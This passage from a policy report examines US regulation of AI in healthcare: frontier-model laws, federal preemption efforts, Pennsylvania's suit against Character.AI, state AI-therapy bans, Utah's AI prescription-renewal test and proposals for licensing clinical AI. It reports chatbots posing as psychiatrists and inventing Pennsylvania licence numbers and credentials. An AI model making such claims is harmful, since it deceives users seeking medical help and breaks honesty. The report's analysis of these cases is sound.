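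*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these laws and the EU's rules also agree that developers should assess severe risks, reduce them, and publish a safety framework. But the EU's rules cover more models, because their computing threshold is lower and the EU can designate smaller models. They also include harms such as large-scale manipulation, while the state laws concentrate on disasters involving dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

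None of this would help the woman in Munich, because her illness is far below that scale and the Texan company does not become a frontier developer by running an agent on someone else's frontier model. The state frontier laws determine who oversees the developer, but not which state's law governs what an agent does for a particular customer.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's administration objects to states regulating AI separately. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information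 Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation reported in a June commentary that the Commerce Department had still not published its list of onerous laws, due by 11 March, and that the Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard without that list.

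The task force's first success came in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act regulated AI that helps make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than focusing on frontier models. On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the court blocked enforcement completely three days later.

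However, Broadband Breakfast notes that Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the challenges to it. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The case shows that a lawsuit can persuade a state to retreat, but it sets no precedent to use against California or New York.

In a legislative framework released on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for a federal law to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that existing federal law implicitly overrides an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC objected that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement can explain how an agency interprets the law,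 but a court would still have to find that the state act conflicts with a federal statute.

The administration has been more willing to intervene on national security grounds. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive's connecting factor was the user's nationality, which is not used in the GDPR, the AI Act or the state frontier laws. A company can estimate a user's location from a network address, but it has to ask for documents to establish citizenship.

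### Interstate commerce and pork

The Justice Department's task force was assigned to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The argument has some force for AI models. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one model and then offer it everywhere. If California required changes to how the developer trains or tests the model, people in Ohio would get the changed model too, although they never voted for California's legislators. Each of the fifty states could impose its own requirements on the same model.

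The pork industry brought much the same complaint to the Supreme Court about a law that Californian voters passed in 2018. The law banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. The industry argued that because one pig's meat goes to customers in many states, farmers everywhere would have to rebuild their barns to comply.

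In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected the idea that the Constitution forbids almost all state laws that in practice control business in other states. The pork industry did not claim that California's law favoured the state's own farmers. If states may regulate pork sold to their residents even when this affects farms in Iowa, they can probably regulate AI models offered to their residents even when this affects training elsewhere.

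The decision gives developers more hope under the test that weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits, which the doctors failed in New Jersey. The pork producers lost that argument by five votes to four, with no majority agreeing on why. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Justice Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh that burden against a moral benefit like the humane treatment of pigs. She might find it easier to weigh compliance costs against the deaths or financial losses an AI law was meant to prevent.

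A developer would still have to prove a heavy burden, which looks difficult under the frontier laws because they apply their main duties to very large companies and mostly require documents that those companies can reuse. A state law that forced a developer to retrain its model would be easier to challenge, especially if another state required the opposite.

The frontier laws have a different weakness. California's pork law applied to meat sold in the state, but SB 53 defines a developer without requiring a sale there. Its duties also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let the state block takeover offers even when none of the shareholders lived there. *Ross* distinguished that case as one about direct regulation of transactions with no connection to the state. A developer elsewhere that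 had not yet released its model in California could try to argue that its case is like *Edgar*. New York's territorial condition makes that argument harder there.

*Ross* also mentioned a simpler remedy, which is for Congress to preempt the state rules.

### Congress before and after the midterms

Congress had already declined to override state AI laws wholesale when the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a more limited draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and would have adopted much of the content of state frontier laws as federal law.

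The draft left states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI systems after release. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that the line between regulating use and regulating development would be hard to draw. For example, a state might forbid health agents to change a prescription without a doctor's approval. This law would regulate use if a deployer could comply by adding a step to its software, but if the developer had to train the model differently, it could argue that the state was regulating development.

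Critics also objected that states would lose authority. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A House Democratic commission on AI refused to use the draft as a basis for talks. Anthropic, which the law would have regulated, wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

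The sponsors responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It therefore relies on Congress's power over commerce, which avoids the need to choose between the developer's state and the user's.

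The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobedience could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the other duties. California's attorney general could then still sue a developer, but under the federal rule instead of California's.

In November the Democrats won control of the House from January 2027, and the debate moved towards the states. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This answers Haworth's objection, but it gives developers less of the uniformity they wanted. Someone would also have to decide which law protects people more. For example, a 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than a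 15-day one, but a state law with the shorter deadline might cover fewer incidents.

The president could also veto a stronger bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation and the administration to prefer light regulation. He sees the threat of a veto as a chance for compromise. But the threat could just as easily lead to no law at all, which would leave the state frontier laws in force and developers free to challenge them one at a time.

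Either outcome would leave much of the authority over health agents with the states. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable laws and state rules for the companies that deploy AI systems, and a medical practice act is a generally applicable law. A federal regulator could suspend the model behind the Texan company's agent in an emergency, but each state would still decide whether the agent may prescribe to patients there.

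## AI services before the licensing authorities, 2025 and 2026

States have applied their ordinary licensing laws to AI without waiting for Congress. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued a chatbot company for practising medicine without a licence, while Utah was promising not to enforce its licensing law against a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Seven other states had banned AI therapy by November. Most of these measures depend on where the user is located, as American medical licensing has since the 1990s, but Utah's depends on where the user lives.

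### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a website and app where people talk to AI characters. Users have created more than 18 million of them. The company is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in Redwood City, California. Pennsylvania's medical board sued it in a state court on 1 May 2026.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his government email address. He searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

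The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in Britain. Those credentials would not have allowed even a real British psychiatrist to treat him in Pennsylvania, so he asked about a licence there. The chatbot said it had one and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

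The petition gives little explanation of why Pennsylvania's law applies. It states that the company markets Character.AI nationwide, that people in Pennsylvania can use it, and that the investigator was in Harrisburg when he used it. Its sections on jurisdiction and the parties mention no office, staff or servers in the state.

That might be a weakness because this is a civil case. California could prosecute Christian Hageseth without satisfying the "minimum contacts" test, but Pennsylvania has to satisfy it. The company could argue that it treats Pennsylvania like everywhere else. However, it sells a $9.99 monthly subscription and its software holds individual conversations with users, which is much more contact than a passive website. In this conversation, the software also produced a false claim specifically about Pennsylvania.

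Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board seek an injunction against unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was harmed, so a conversation with an investigator posing as a patient may be enough. The California court took a similar view of Hageseth's offence, which was complete once he had prescribed for someone in the state.

The petition's central accusation is that the company let a character present itself as a licensed doctor. This makes the case easier to prove, since the board only has to check a licence number against its own register. But a victory would not settle the harder question of whether a chatbot practises medicine if it gives the same advice about depression without claiming a licence.

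According to Fortune (2026), Pennsylvania wants the court to stop the company's chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would take effect before a full trial. The company could comply by removing doctor characters for everyone or by blocking them only in Pennsylvania, which would require it to know where its users are.

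Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI is the state's first against a chatbot's owner over the chatbot's medical content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The company could argue that its characters are fictional. That defence may work when a user asks for a story about a doctor, but it is less convincing when a user describes symptoms, asks directly about a licence and is given a licence number.

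A second defence could be Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A commentator quoted by TechTarget expected the company to rely on it. Users create the characters, so the company can say that a user decided to make Emilie a psychiatrist. But the company's own model, not a user, generated the licence number. The company could also raise free speech, although the federal appeals court for the region has since upheld New Jersey's licence requirement for medical advice, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports.

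The court had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

Other companies' chatbots behave in much the same way. Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organisation, sought out ten popular companion and role-playing services and gave chatbots lists of symptoms. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter had to prompt them for the numbers, and on some services also wrote the description that made the chatbot a doctor. The test shows that these services lacked an effective safeguard against false licence numbers, but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

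Pennsylvania has set up a form, a hotline and a 12-member task force to handle complaints about such chatbots. But suing one company at a time will be slow if users can create another chatbot that poses as a doctor in minutes.

### The company's bankruptcy in Delaware

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was already facing lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, but it generally lets governments continue cases that enforce their regulatory powers, as long as they do not try to collect money. Pennsylvania's request for an injunction should fit that exception.

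The filing still changed where the states had to argue. Dozens of attorneys general had been negotiating with the company over problems that included chatbots posing as professionals, but they had not reached an agreement. Two days after the filing, they submitted a joint notice to the bankruptcy court in Delaware. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they wanted any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The notice cited Pennsylvania's case and reserved the states' right to object to a sale.

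In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that a draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions, though the court could still include conditions in its order approving the sale. On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the platform's buyer. The buyer had existed for only a few weeks. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the approval hearing.

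A buyer that acquired the company free of old claims would still have to obey Pennsylvania's law, and the board could accuse it of a new violation if it kept Emilie online. But the board might have to start a new case against the buyer, who might not be bound by the old company's voluntary promises. A doctor cannot sell a medical licence, so a board always knows whom it has approved. No board had approved anyone to run Character.AI, so none had a say over its new owner except through the courts.

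### State bans on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada and Illinois passed their laws first, in 2025, and the two laws differ in whom they apply to.

Illinois forbids any person or company to offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

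Nevada's law targets AI providers more directly. It bars them from offering people in Nevada a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it, and from claiming that a system can provide such care. The maximum penalty is $15,000.

Both laws apply when the user is in the state, so they cover a company in Texas or Germany if it offers AI therapy in Chicago or Las Vegas. Enforcement remains a problem. Illinois could fine a company in another state, but if the company had no assets in Illinois, collecting the fine would require help from a court elsewhere. The company could then argue that a fine payable to Illinois is a penalty that other states need not enforce, as the New York clerk's lawyers argued about Texas's judgment against Margaret Carpenter. The company's home state would have less reason to resist than New York had, unless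 that state had a law protecting AI therapy. Collecting from a company abroad would be even harder.

Many American companies will probably comply anyway, because they have investors, customers and reputations to protect. The AI therapy app Ash, for example, blocked users in Illinois after the ban. Others may call their product a "wellness" service or a companion. Nevada's wording leaves room for this, since a general-purpose chatbot may discuss depression every day even though nobody specifically programmed it to provide therapy. The bans could therefore push people from specialised services to general-purpose chatbots.

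These bans are also stricter than the licensing rules for doctors. A cancer specialist in Boston who wants to advise a family in New Jersey can apply for a New Jersey licence. The maker of an AI therapist cannot apply for an equivalent licence in Illinois, however well its system performs. It must put a licensed human in charge of the therapy or stop offering it in the state.

### A patient's lawsuit against OpenAI

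Patients can also sue. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a Florida pastor alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says that he delayed seeking care as a result and suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

The pastor sued in a California state court. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so the court can hear a case against it, and a judgment there would be easy to enforce. Under the patient-location rule, however, any medical practice took place in Florida, where the pastor was. If ChatGPT's advice counted as medical practice at all, Florida's licensing law would decide whether it was lawful.

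A court can apply different states' laws to different issues in the same case. The pastor might want Florida law to decide whether OpenAI needed a licence and California law to decide which defences OpenAI can raise, because California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could reply that California wrote that rule for its own residents, but California also has an interest in how companies based there behave.

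A missing licence would help a private plaintiff less than it helps Pennsylvania's board. The board can win without proving that a patient was injured, but a plaintiff seeking compensation normally has to prove that the defendant caused an injury. The lack of a licence does not prove that the advice was wrong or that better advice would have sent the patient to hospital sooner.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

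Utah took the opposite approach from Pennsylvania. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign regulatory mitigation agreements that let a company test an AI service for a limited period with some rules suspended. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed one with Doctronic, a health technology company, for an AI that renews prescriptions. The agreement was to last 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more.

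Doctronic already offered free, anonymous health conversations with an AI and $39 video visits with human physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name on it matches hers. It looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a provider licensed in Utah.

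The AI then asks the patient about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and any recent changes in her health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription, labelled as coming from an AI, to the pharmacy she chooses. The pharmacist can refer the prescription to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any stage.

This is much closer supervision than John McKay received when he ordered fluoxetine from a website in 2005. Fluoxetine is on Doctronic's list of permitted drugs, but McKay could not have got it from the AI without an existing prescription in his own name.

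To make the test possible, Utah's licensing division promised not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription under the agreement. The promise extends to a health professional whose only role is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, and who could otherwise face discipline for putting their name to decisions they had not made. The division also suspended some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

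The agreement does not suspend anything else. Federal law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue. The office can end the test at any time for any reason. Doctronic must have adequate financial resources and protect the state from claims arising from the company's work, but the agreement does not list malpractice insurance among its obligations.

Human review decreases as the test proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

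A small sample can reveal common mistakes but easily misses rare ones. Suppose the AI approved 2,000 renewals in a month and two were dangerous. A random 5 per cent sample would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 per cent sample about a one in five chance. The test would then depend heavily on pharmacists and on the AI's ability to recognise a difficult case.

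### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the test immediately. They were concerned that the AI would authorise refills without the clinical oversight patients need.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the AI would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. It added that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before it began, and that the board should have discussed its letter in a public meeting. It also noted that the board's role is advisory.

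The officials were right about the risk at that point, because a test in which a physician approves everything differs little from ordinary practice. But the board was objecting to a plan meant to remove that approval later. Involving the board only then would have been worse for both sides. The officials did offer to share data and consult the board on future projects.

The dispute also shows that parts of the same state government can disagree about whether to license an AI. In Pennsylvania, the medical board went to court to stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor. In Utah, an office in the commerce department made an exception to the licensing law, and most of the medical board opposed it. Officials elsewhere who are asked to trust Utah's judgement might reasonably want to know which part of its government made the decision.

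Two weeks later the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its own review of the test, *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which accepted some of the critics' points. An AI given only a record of past prescriptions may miss a recent blood test, a new kidney problem or a pregnancy. The office conceded that these gaps matter most in long-term conditions, which Doctronic's AI handles.

The office still decided against requiring access to a patient's full medical record. By one estimate it cited, about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people who need the service most. The office also noted that pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills of many drugs without a prescriber's approval. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that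 it record why any patients decline.

The office was firmer about particular drugs. It wanted flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, taken off the list of about 190 medicines. For the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, regular physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results. It also wanted a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's own statement that the list already excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

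Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for prescription renewals, since the company was now taking part in clinical decisions. Liability matters more here than it would for a doctor, because Utah had suspended the licensing penalties that would normally deter bad practice. Without the threat of a lawsuit, the main remaining sanction would have been to end the agreement.

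### What the first results show

After about three months of operation, neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy of a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When physicians disagreed with the AI, the risk was rated as none, minor, or minor to moderate on an established scale. Outside testers who tried to defeat the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

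This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test was still in its first phase, which the agreement reserves for the first 250 patients, so the numbers were probably small. Even if all 250 patients had avoided a serious incident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 80. Physicians had also approved every renewal, so the results cannot show how safe the AI would be without a physician.

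The office had no strong evidence of benefits either. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient. To show that the service improves health, the office would need to compare how reliably similar patients take their medicine with and without it.

### Leaving Utah with an AI prescription

Utah's agreement applies to "a Utah resident's verified prescription" and to pharmacists licensed in Utah. The state's definition of medical practice, adopted in 1996, covers treatment of any human within the state. The agreement therefore depends on where the patient lives, while the definition depends on where the patient is, so they don't match for Utah residents who are out of state or for visitors to Utah.

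| Patient | Does Utah's agreement cover the renewal? | Where the care takes place under the patient-location rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah resident at home | Yes | Utah |
| Utah resident visiting Idaho | Apparently, if a pharmacist licensed in Utah fills it | Idaho |
| Idaho resident visiting Utah | No | Utah |

The second patient's case is the most difficult. Utah has promised not to punish Doctronic for renewing her prescription, but it cannot make that promise for Idaho. The agreement therefore requires Doctronic to get any permission it needs from other authorities. If Idaho regarded the renewal as unlicensed practice on its territory, the company could not use Utah's agreement as a defence.

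Doctronic also could not ask Idaho to recognise a Utah licence, because its AI does not have one. The compacts for nurses, doctors and psychologists all require the professional to hold a licence in one state first. Utah has given Doctronic only a temporary promise not to enforce certain rules, which the company may not transfer without the office's consent.

A pharmacist in Idaho would also have to decide whether to fill the prescription. In the first phase, a Utah physician has approved it, so the pharmacist may be able to treat it like any other prescription from a doctor in another state. Once the AI can act before a physician reviews its decision, the person named on the prescription may never have looked at the case. The pharmacist would at least have the label as a warning, which German pharmacists lacked when their law required them to refuse prescriptions from doctors who had never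 met the patient.

The named prescriber also takes a risk, because Utah's promise covers only action by its own licensing division. If a doctor also holds an Idaho licence, Idaho's board could investigate her for lending her name to an AI's decision about a patient in Idaho. If Idaho revoked a licence she had obtained through the medical compact, her other compact licences could be suspended for up to 90 days. A doctor who wants to work with an AI in one state might therefore be safer without licences in several others.

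### Checking where the patient is

Any rule based on the user's location requires the company to find out where the user is. Doctronic's procedure verifies the patient's identity and that the prescription is hers, but the agreement describes no separate check that she is physically in Utah when she requests a renewal. An identity document may show a Utah address, which is some evidence of residence, but the address may be years out of date, and even a Utah resident may be in Idaho when she makes the request.

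The simplest check is to ask patients where they are, as many telehealth doctors do at the start of a call. This works for honest patients who understand why the question matters. But a patient who needs her blood-pressure tablets has a reason to lie if she suspects that the true answer will prevent her from getting them.

A company can also estimate a user's location from their network address without asking. But a virtual private network, which people in Iran have used to reach Women on Web, can make a user appear to be in another state, and an employer's network can do the same by accident. Location data from a phone is usually more precise, but users can refuse to share it, and determined users can falsify it. American sports-betting apps combine several such signals because they may accept bets only from people inside certain states. Health services could do the same, but they would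 then collect a detailed record of where sick people go.

Near a border, even a good estimate of a user's location can put them in the wrong state. Wendover in Utah and West Wendover in Nevada are effectively one town with a state line through it. Nevada bans AI therapy and Utah does not, so an error of a mile could lead a service to apply the wrong state's law.

Prescriptions provide another check on the patient's location, because the pharmacy's records show where the patient collected the tablets or had them delivered. The agreement makes some use of this by requiring a pharmacist licensed in Utah, although a mail-order pharmacy could hold a Utah licence and post the tablets elsewhere. When someone talks to an AI about depression, nothing is delivered, so the company has to rely on what the user says or on data from the user's device.

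## Who should license a clinical AI: each state, a compact or the nation

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions in Utah without a licence, but several recent proposals would create one for clinical AI. They differ on whether the states or the federal government should issue the licence, and whether it should go to the model's developer or to the company or clinic that offers the model to patients.

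### Licensing an AI like a clinician

The FDA regulates medical software as a device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A product built on a large language model can do many tasks, and several companies may have contributed to it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern therefore suggest licensing such products much as states license clinicians. They propose a role like that of a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who works with a doctor, because they think independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch".

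According to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, an AI would pass tests of particular skills and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. The tests would change over time, and the AI would have to pass them every year. A board could put it on probation, demand a software patch or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for closely supervised work, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy.

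Bressman and colleagues prefer a new federal board to run the system, but they describe how existing bodies could share the work. The FDA would assess an AI before its release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle later oversight and discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent.

The developer would hold the licence for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working*, a note from a health law centre at Harvard. But if twenty health services ran on one model, revoking its licence would stop all twenty, including those that had used the model carefully. The journal's editorial, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, called the proposal a "clever thought experiment".

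Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel went further in the medical journal *JAMA* on 29 April 2026, proposing to license AI agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to an extract in Hodges's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman told Penn LDI that only such agents could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the benefit of tools that help clinicians depends on how many clinicians there are.

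He gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would take all three parts of the national examination for doctors and any relevant specialty examinations, and would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed well, it would receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would need renewal after a year or two.

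The examination is the weakest of these checks. Teachers and senior colleagues have watched a human candidate for years, but an AI has no such record and may have seen very similar questions in training, so most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised period. Bergman himself warns that an AI can perform well in its vendor's reports but badly on another hospital's patients, so he wants every health system to test it locally. A national certificate could not replace those tests.

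Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, fund it with fees from developers and make its certificates binding on the states. States would stop certifying competence but keep their rules on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage.

This division could fail where states disagree most. Suppose the office certified an AI to provide therapy on its own. Illinois requires a licensed professional to conduct therapy, which is a rule about supervision. The statute would have to specify whether Illinois could keep that rule. If it could, the certificate would be of little use there. Otherwise, Congress would be overruling Illinois on whether AI therapy should be legal, as well as on whether this AI is competent.

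### The Healthy Technology Act

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill before Congress, deals only with prescribing. Federal law on prescription drugs refers to a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The bill would count an AI as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the AI. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025. A 2023 version had the same wording. According to PolicySoup, which tracks legislation, the bill was still with a House committee in July 2026.

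Under the bill, an AI could prescribe only if both the state and the FDA allowed it. Illinois could keep AI prescribers out by not authorizing them. The bill refers to "the State involved" without defining it. Under the patient-location rule this would be the patient's state, but the company's or the pharmacy's state is arguably involved too. If a Utah resident asked for a renewal while visiting Idaho, the AI would probably need an Idaho statute authorizing it, even if Utah had tested it thoroughly.

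### Recognition from one state to the next

The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, wants states to create the licence themselves. Its model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license the company that operates a clinical AI. The company would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and, if its AI acted autonomously, a medical director who is a licensed physician. It would normally start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as human clinicians.

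The model law also gives the regulator 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 in some cases. If the regulator missed that deadline, the company could get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. A small state with few AI experts might miss the deadline often.

Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* and Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) are versions of the model law. Iowa's bill would oblige the state to license a company that already has unrestricted permission to offer similar services in another state. Its board could refuse on only three grounds:

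- the other state protects patients materially less well;
- the company is not in good standing or faces disciplinary action;
- the company wants to do more in Iowa than the other state allows.

This is mutual recognition without a compact. A state can adopt it alone and repeal it without giving a year's notice. But Iowa's board would have to judge another state's whole regulatory system, whereas the members of a compact agree on minimum standards in advance. Under the recognition clause, the board also checks a company's standing only when the company applies, and the clause has no equivalent of the medical compact's automatic discipline afterwards.

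Doctronic could not use this clause because its permission in Utah is temporary and heavily restricted. A separate clause would let companies from another state's testing programme join Iowa's. That might help Doctronic if Iowa considered Utah's programme similar enough and treated Doctronic's Utah agreement as a licence.

### The professional bodies and the objectors

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Bergman's rural clinic may have no treating physician, so a doctor elsewhere would have to direct the AI, which would limit the extra capacity he hopes for.

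The delegates also asked the AMA to study licences for such systems. The AMA rejects licensing AI as a physician (the full title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* adds "Not AI"), but it may still accept a different kind of licence. In October it issued a framework for AI agents based on the principle that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework includes questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure.

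Doctors have a financial interest in these rules. The Cicero Institute's model law tries to limit their influence by requiring two-thirds of an advisory board to approve any new rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do. But this requirement could also block a restriction that patients need, even if most of the board supports it.

Other critics reject the whole idea of licensing software. In July 2026 eleven organisations, including unions and patient advocates, wrote to the FSMB about AI that renews prescriptions. In the letter, Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, they argue that no AI takes on a professional's ethical duties. They want a licensed clinician to meaningfully review the patient's circumstances and remain accountable for every diagnosis, prescription and renewal.

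The letter also warns that busy clinicians tend to approve whatever an AI recommends. This is a good reason to distrust Utah's plan to reduce human review, but it also weakens the case for relying on clinicians as the safeguard. If a doctor approves hundreds of renewals a day without reading them, patients can blame her, but her licence does little to protect them. The organisations would require companies to record when clinicians reject or change the AI's recommendations. Those records would help boards detect automatic approval, though a low rejection rate could also mean the AI was usually right.

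The FSMB has not taken a side. In May it formed a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)). Its views matter because it wrote both the 1996 model act and the medical compact, and it would be the natural author of a compact for AI. One doctor was worried enough to propose, in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), that the AMA draft legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI. But the FSMB issues no licences, and state legislators would decide whether AI could be licensed independently.

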